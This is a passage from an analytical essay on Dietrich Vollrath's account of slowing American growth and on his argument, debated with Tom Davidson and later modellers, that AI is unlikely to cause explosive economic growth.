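On output per worker, though, the Harvard economist Edward Glaeser strongly supports Vollrath. In the Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review*, Glaeser calculates that it grew by 1.38% a year from 1970 to 2000 and by 1.29% a year from 2000 to 2019, a slight slowdown. In *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao likewise found that ageing has widened the gap between growth per head and growth per working-age adult in many advanced economies.

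Market power may also have slowed growth. Firms have raised their prices further above their costs, and those with fewer competitors have invested less, even when investors thought their prospects were good. Vollrath accepts this evidence but doesn't think it shows that market power caused the slowdown. He argues that the average markup rose because production shifted towards high-markup firms, whose products are more valuable, and that this shift raised GDP growth. He also says that lower investment explains little of the slowdown. This second argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on measuring capital relative to output. Market power could also have discouraged new firms, in which case his 0.15 already includes some of its effect.

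Inequality could slow growth if poor families can't afford enough education, or speed the shift to services if the rich spend a larger share of their income on services than the poor do. Vollrath judged both effects too small to explain much of the slowdown.

The argument about regulation is harder to settle. Vollrath points out that tax rates fell as the slowdown began, and that heavily regulated states and industries did not grow more slowly than others. He argues that the number of customers a new firm can reach matters more to it than taxes or regulation. Glaeser thinks the economy has used up the best opportunities in lightly regulated industries, and that those remaining are in healthcare, construction and other industries where rules obstruct them. He doubts that many services need a fixed amount of labour in the way a string quartet does. If he is right, some of the slow productivity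 growth that Vollrath treats as inherent in services is a policy failure. Comparing industries by how much regulation they have won't rule this out, because a few badly designed rules can do more harm than many harmless ones.

Edwards also argues that the recessions of 2000–01 and 2008–09 cut demand, and that a sixteen-year average makes this temporary damage look like a permanent change in supply. Vollrath replies that growth had already fallen to 1.21% a year between 2000 and 2008, before most of the financial crisis, and that the twentieth century had deep recessions too.

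### Who received the growth

Real weekly earnings for the median American worker rose by only 6% between 1979 and 2019, or about 0.15% a year. Glaeser thinks this is more worrying than the slowdown. At the growth rates he gives, output per worker would have risen by roughly 70% over the same period.

Open Letters Review's *Fully Grown by Dietrich Vollrath* quotes Vollrath's position that America may have a problem with distribution but doesn't have one with growth. This works as a reply about the causes of the slowdown, because weak pay growth began decades before 2000, but it gives less support for calling the slowdown a success. A typical worker whose pay barely rose may not feel that the economy has already provided enough, and Vollrath himself says his argument does not make conditions fair.

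### How his view differs from degrowth

The book appeared as degrowth was attracting attention, and journalists linked the two. In *Can We Have Prosperity Without Growth?*, a New Yorker article on the movement, Cassidy (2020) called Vollrath a "slowther" but noted that he based his argument on people's own choices, not on environmental damage. Giorgos Kallis, a leading advocate of degrowth, cited Vollrath in Cato Unbound's *Why Malthus’s Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong* (2021) while arguing that rich countries should deliberately slow down.

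Vollrath does not advocate degrowth, which Parrique's *A response to Daniel Susskind* defines as a democratically planned reduction of production and consumption to shrink ecological footprints. On a radio programme with the ecological economist Kate Raworth, he said he was not proposing a target of zero or slow growth, according to NPR Illinois' summary, *Why A New Wave Of Economists Are Championing Slow Economic Growth* (2020). He wants productivity to keep rising because people can then choose between more output and longer holidays.

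Vollrath recommends speeding up growth by admitting more immigrants. He calculates that another 255,000 of working age each year, an increase of about a third over the level at the time, would let the working-age population keep pace with the total population. Unlike degrowth advocates, he does not object to more output, only to treating slow growth as proof of failure.

### Europe, and America since 2016

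Vollrath extended the argument to Europe in blog posts in June 2023. He subtitled the one on productivity "More unintended consequences of things going right", and the follow-up on the labour force "You can always blame the Baby Boom". Later that year he argued that growth in rich countries need not settle at a steady rate, and that it will keep falling if people keep spending more on the industries that improve slowly.

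*Demographic Obstacles to European Growth* supports part of Vollrath's argument, linking slower growth in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom to ageing. But it also attributes some of the slowdown to the taxes that fund pensions, which discourage work and saving and which governments can change. The IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook for Europe, October 2025* blames lagging reforms and poorly integrated markets, and treats these as problems Europe can solve. Europe's wide productivity gap with the United States supports the IMF's view, because America is also rich, ageing and dominated by services, so those traits alone can't explain the gap. Australia also fits Vollrath's account badly. Edwards found that its workforce participation had reached a record high, and that weak investment and productivity did more to slow its growth.

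American growth has recovered. Output per head grew a little under 2% a year between 2016 and 2024, even with the pandemic, according to official output and population figures. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita*, it was 1.8% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and annual gains in the previous four quarters ranged from 1.6% to 2.3%. This is closer to the old 2.25% than to the 1% that Vollrath set out to explain, although the boomers have kept retiring and he expected the demographic drag to last for decades. His accounting for 2000–2016 may still be right. But the recovery suggests that Edwards had a point about the recessions, and that 1% was a poor guide to how fast a fully grown economy can expand.

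## The argument against explosive growth from AI

Vollrath's doubts that AI will cause explosive growth rest largely on the Baumol effect, the shift of spending towards sectors where productivity grows slowly. He also used this effect to explain part of the slowdown in American growth. He has set out his doubts at least twice, first in a review of Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and then in a blog post of 11 July 2023, "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?", subtitled "You don't even need to read this. The answer is No."

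The published review identifies him only as "Reviewer", but Davidson thanks him in the report for his comments, and a later online discussion quotes the main passage under his name.

### Davidson's case and Vollrath's odds

Davidson (2021) asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, published on 25 June, whether gross world product (GWP), or total world output, could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. GWP would double in less than three years at 30% annual growth, compared with 23 years at 3%.

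GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson explains the acceleration with a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do people's jobs would restore it, because extra output could fund more AI systems, which would find more ideas.

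Davidson put the chance that such AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance of explosive growth if it does at more than one in three. The product of these is the figure in his main text, a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. His appendix gives that chance as about 30%.

Vollrath thought the draft treated acceleration as the default and left sceptics to argue against it. He gave the example of a baby that triples its weight in its first year and would weigh 2.7 billion pounds at 18 if the trend continued. Nobody expects this because biology explains why growth slows. He wanted Davidson to start from the steady growth of the last 150 years and say what would have to change for growth to accelerate. Davidson replied that he had meant to contrast the two trends, and he edited his abstract. Vollrath did accept that a lack of precedent proves little, since someone asked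 in 1750 would have forecast no growth.

On the review form, he then had to assume AI that can replace humans in all tasks. He put the chance of explosive growth at about 20% for productivity and about 0% for output, so he thinks output almost certainly won't grow explosively even if productivity does.

### Taking the gains as free time

His first argument is that people can use higher productivity to work less instead of producing more. Suppose productivity grows by 30% a year and only a third of that reaches wages. Pay then doubles about every seven years, and someone who starts work at 21 earns nearly four times as much by 35, before any promotion. Vollrath thinks many people in that position would retire early or work 15 hours a week. If labour and capital fell as fast as productivity rose, output wouldn't grow at all.

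In the 2023 post, Vollrath makes the same argument with farmland. He was commenting on a debate in Asterisk, *The Great Inflection?*, in which Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Matt Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. Vollrath's answer was a flat "No", which made him much more sceptical than Clancy. His example was a machine that uses AI to recognise weeds and kill them with a laser. If AI made farming ten times as productive, farmers could grow ten times as much food, or the same amount on a tenth of the land. The second choice would be wonderful for the environment but add nothing to agricultural output.

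This is a good reason not to treat growth as a measure of how much AI matters, but a weak reason to expect no growth, because inputs would have to shrink too quickly. To cancel productivity growth of 30% a year, they would have to fall by about 23% every year, and after ten years the economy would be using 7% of what it started with. Cutting the working week from 40 hours to 15 would offset less than four years of such growth, even if labour were the only input.

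Past behaviour also suggests that working less would only partly offset productivity growth. In Vollrath's own accounting for the United States between 1950 and 2000, falling hours offset roughly a sixth of productivity growth. At the same proportion, productivity growth of 30% would produce output growth of about 25%. People might well choose much more leisure once they were much richer, but nobody has yet been able to observe this. The farmland example also leaves out what workers and machines can produce after they leave farming, as they did in the twentieth century.

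In their email exchange, Davidson replied that human hours may stop mattering. If robots do the work, people can take the whole year off without reducing the inputs to production. Vollrath agreed that this was probably right eventually, but said that people might then stop adding robots: "How many robot servants can one family use?" Davidson asked whether the question therefore came back to demand, and Vollrath said yes, so the first argument depends on the second.

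### The pull of the slowest sector

Vollrath's second argument is that explosive growth may "eat itself". AI will improve some products faster than others, and because people treat broad groups of goods as complements, the Baumol effect will pull the whole economy's growth rate towards that of the slowest-improving products.

In the review he imagines product A with productivity growth of 50% a year and product B with 10%. He doesn't work the case through, but it is easy to do with two extra assumptions, chosen here only for illustration. People start by spending equally on both, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, meaning that when A becomes 10% cheaper relative to B, people buy only about 5% more of it relative to B. After t years the ratio of spending on A to spending on B is then

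(1.1/1.5)^(t/2)

which shrinks by about 14% a year.

| Year | Share of spending on A | Growth of the economy | Output, with total inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 1 |
| 10 | 17% | 17% | 7 times |
| 20 | 4% | 12% | 25 times |

Growth slows quickly, as Vollrath says, but the economy still grows 25-fold in twenty years, and growth settles at 10%, several times today's rate. The result is much bleaker in another case he mentions, in which A improves by 100% a year and B doesn't improve at all. On the same assumptions, growth falls from 50% to 3% within ten years, and output can never exceed four times its starting level, however productive A becomes.

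Growth therefore depends on how fast the slowest products improve. In the online discussion that quoted Vollrath, one commenter called it an unbelievable assumption that AI would improve every product equally. Another replied that explosive growth doesn't need equal improvement, only fast enough improvement in the slow sectors. If B grew by 30% a year, this commenter argued, the economy would grow by at least 30% whatever happened to A. The same commenter added that the argument, stated without numbers, would have implied that 3% growth was impossible for a farming society.

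Vollrath had already accepted the first of these points in his review, where he wrote that if the slowest product improved by 20% a year, economic growth would tend towards 20%. He doubts that this could happen. He asks how AI would innovate on a massage parlour, a restaurant meal or an exercise class, and he suspects that people often don't want it to. A faster dinner in a good restaurant, for example, is a worse dinner. His "pet prediction", which he calls pure speculation, is that faster progress elsewhere will push people into making things by hand, and that sellers will advertise the inefficiency.

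Davidson accepts the basic mechanism in his report. Farming has gone from a very large share of the economy to a small one, so better farming now barely affects total growth. But he thinks AI could differ from earlier automation because it might leave no slow sector. Even if humans keep some tasks, growth could be explosive for a while before those tasks take up most spending.

He also doubts that a taste for human service would hold everyone back. If spending on everything else shrank towards zero, countries would be giving up military power, and some would surely refuse. A single group that didn't mind being served by machines could also grow explosively, and would eventually dominate world output. Vollrath conceded the military point, because a country that fears its rivals may buy more weapons as they get cheaper, but he didn't say how large a share of the economy such spending might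 be.

### Do the concessions fit with 0%?

Vollrath conceded a good deal more in the review and the emails. He called the automation of research the best argument for explosive growth. If the stock of AI doing research grew by 20% a year, while the number of human researchers could grow by only 2%, he expected productivity growth to rise about tenfold. This agrees with the semi-endogenous formula in his textbook. Growth would rise from 1% a year to 10%, which is extraordinary but not explosive. To reach 30%, the stock of AI would have to grow faster.

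Even the tenfold rise may be an overestimate. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes standard models for assuming that any number of researchers can work in parallel. It argues that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful tasks and recombine the results. The article still concludes that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

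He also raised the possibility of growth without new ideas. Robert Solow and Olivier de La Grandville showed that if machines can replace labour easily enough, output per person can keep rising through investment alone. AI might make labour that easy to replace.

Davidson pointed out that demand could still grow, since average world income was about a sixth of the American level and catching up would multiply world output by six. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument, because billions of people still lack the durable goods that people in rich countries take for granted, and demand for these might last a long time. He added, though, that at 30% growth everyone would soon be rich enough for his argument to apply. He also agreed that people may always want better health, so an economy might keep building robots for medical research indefinitely.

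Vollrath was less impressed by the example of the very rich. He said that Jeff Bezos doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators as Vollrath does, and probably buys things that take a lot of labour, such as suits made from hand-spun yarn. To illustrate this, he imagined an economy with 99 ordinary people, who each consume one unit of goods made with one unit of inputs, and one Bezos, who consumes 10,000 units of goods made with two units of inputs each. If everyone consumed like Bezos, output per unit of input would fall slightly, from 0.502 to 0.5.

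That is a fair point about productivity, but GWP measures output, and in this example output rises from 10,099 units to 1,000,000. All of the increase comes from using about 100 times as many inputs. This is close to what Davidson expects from machines that can build more machines, so the example supports his position more than Vollrath's.

Vollrath was sure that productivity would reach a ceiling, but not how high that ceiling was. He thought it might be 100 or 1,000 times today's level and take decades or centuries to reach. At 30% annual growth, a 100-fold increase takes about 18 years and a 1,000-fold increase about 26, so a ceiling that high would still allow explosive growth before productivity reached it.

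In the two-product illustration, the ceiling on output depends on the share of current spending that goes to products AI can't improve. If that share is half, output stops growing at four times its present level. If it is a tenth, output stops at 100 times. So someone who thinks a 100-fold rise is possible should probably also think that the part of the economy AI can't improve might be fairly small.

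None of this makes his 0% forecast strictly inconsistent. Productivity could rise to its ceiling slowly, over centuries. Or productivity growth could only just reach the 30% threshold, in which case a modest taste for leisure would keep output growth below it, at 25% for example, and his forecast would still be correct. But he gave explosive productivity growth a one in five chance. To put the chance of explosive output growth at roughly zero, he needs to be almost certain that people would turn down enough of the gains in every version of that future, and his replies to Davidson don't sound almost certain. Given his arguments, a low probability looks defensible, but zero doesn't.

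### Bottlenecks in the newer models

Later research has tried to estimate how much the slow parts of an economy hold back the rest. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes results from GATE, a model of AI investment and automation built at the research group Epoch AI. In the model's default version, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%.

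GATE includes bottlenecks. Its tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, close to the 0.5 in the illustration above. Potlogea and Ho expected this to restrain growth more than it did. They then added uncertainty among investors, a gap between what AI research is worth to society and what developers earn from it, and workers who can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive at around full automation.

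Potlogea and Ho themselves say that the model's other predictions are a reason for caution. It forecast growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and it implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They can't fully explain why actual investment was so much lower. The model also leaves out the time businesses take to adopt a technology and doesn't model robotics explicitly. They conclude that nobody should be confident in either direction, and they would consider a probability below 1% overconfident.

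The commenter who quoted Vollrath objected instead that GATE in effect has only one consumer good and so leaves out Vollrath's argument altogether. That seems too strong, because complementary tasks slow an economy in much the same way as complementary goods. But a task stops being a bottleneck once a machine can do it, whereas a hand-made suit stays slow to make because the buyer is paying for it to be made by hand. GATE can't be used to determine how much of their income people would spend on such things.

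Vollrath's co-author takes an intermediate position. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. A weak link is a task that is essential and hard to improve. Desktop computers now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

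*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, highlights one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. Results like this are very sensitive to how strongly tasks depend on one another. In the standard formula for complements, making half the inputs unlimited while the other half stays fixed raises output by 19% when the elasticity of substitution is 0.2 and doubles it when the elasticity is 0.5.

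Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti worked out the dynamics in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They first looked at where past growth came from, and found that machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation comes from shifting more tasks to machines, because they improve faster. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

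They then ran the model forward under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only when machines take over the last weak links. Income in the model then becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy but represents growth without limit.

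The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti got their history of which tasks businesses automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Still, both results matter for Vollrath's argument. The first shows that an economy can automate for another fifty years without growth he would call explosive. The second puts an explosion well before 2100, even though the model was built to show how bottlenecks slow growth.

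Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even the fast scenario is too slow. It reads the scenario as reaching 13% growth by 2040 and predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows.

Davidson has since returned to the question with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better technology speeds up further research, and higher output funds more of it. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this means that each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must eventually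 return more than a dollar of output.

In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces runaway growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios also differ in whether automation advances that fast. The economists who build these models agree fairly well on how bottlenecks work, but disagree much more about how quickly AI will get through them.

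### AI's abilities and the growth figures

If explosive growth were close, there should be early signs of it. Davidson's report discusses seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus ran on American data up to 2014, covering measures such as wages and capital's share of income. Five suggested that the economy wasn't heading for explosive growth, and two suggested that it was but wouldn't get there until around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against an explosion before 2040, though not after 2050.

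AI has become far more capable since then. Jones and Tonetti note that the most advanced models can increasingly write code that software engineers used to write, and that specialised models can automate parts of research. But a technology can be powerful without speeding up growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, finds that electricity, antibiotics and the internet apparently did not change that long-run rate.

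This fits Vollrath's 2023 remark that an idea can be amazing without adding to growth. Software is a good example. It makes up only about 2% of the American economy, and Jones estimates that an unlimited free supply would make the country only about 2% richer. The historical record is much weaker evidence about the question in the review, which assumed AI that could replace people in every task, including those in massage parlours and restaurants. Growth figures from an economy where people still do most of that work can't show what would happen if they didn't have to.
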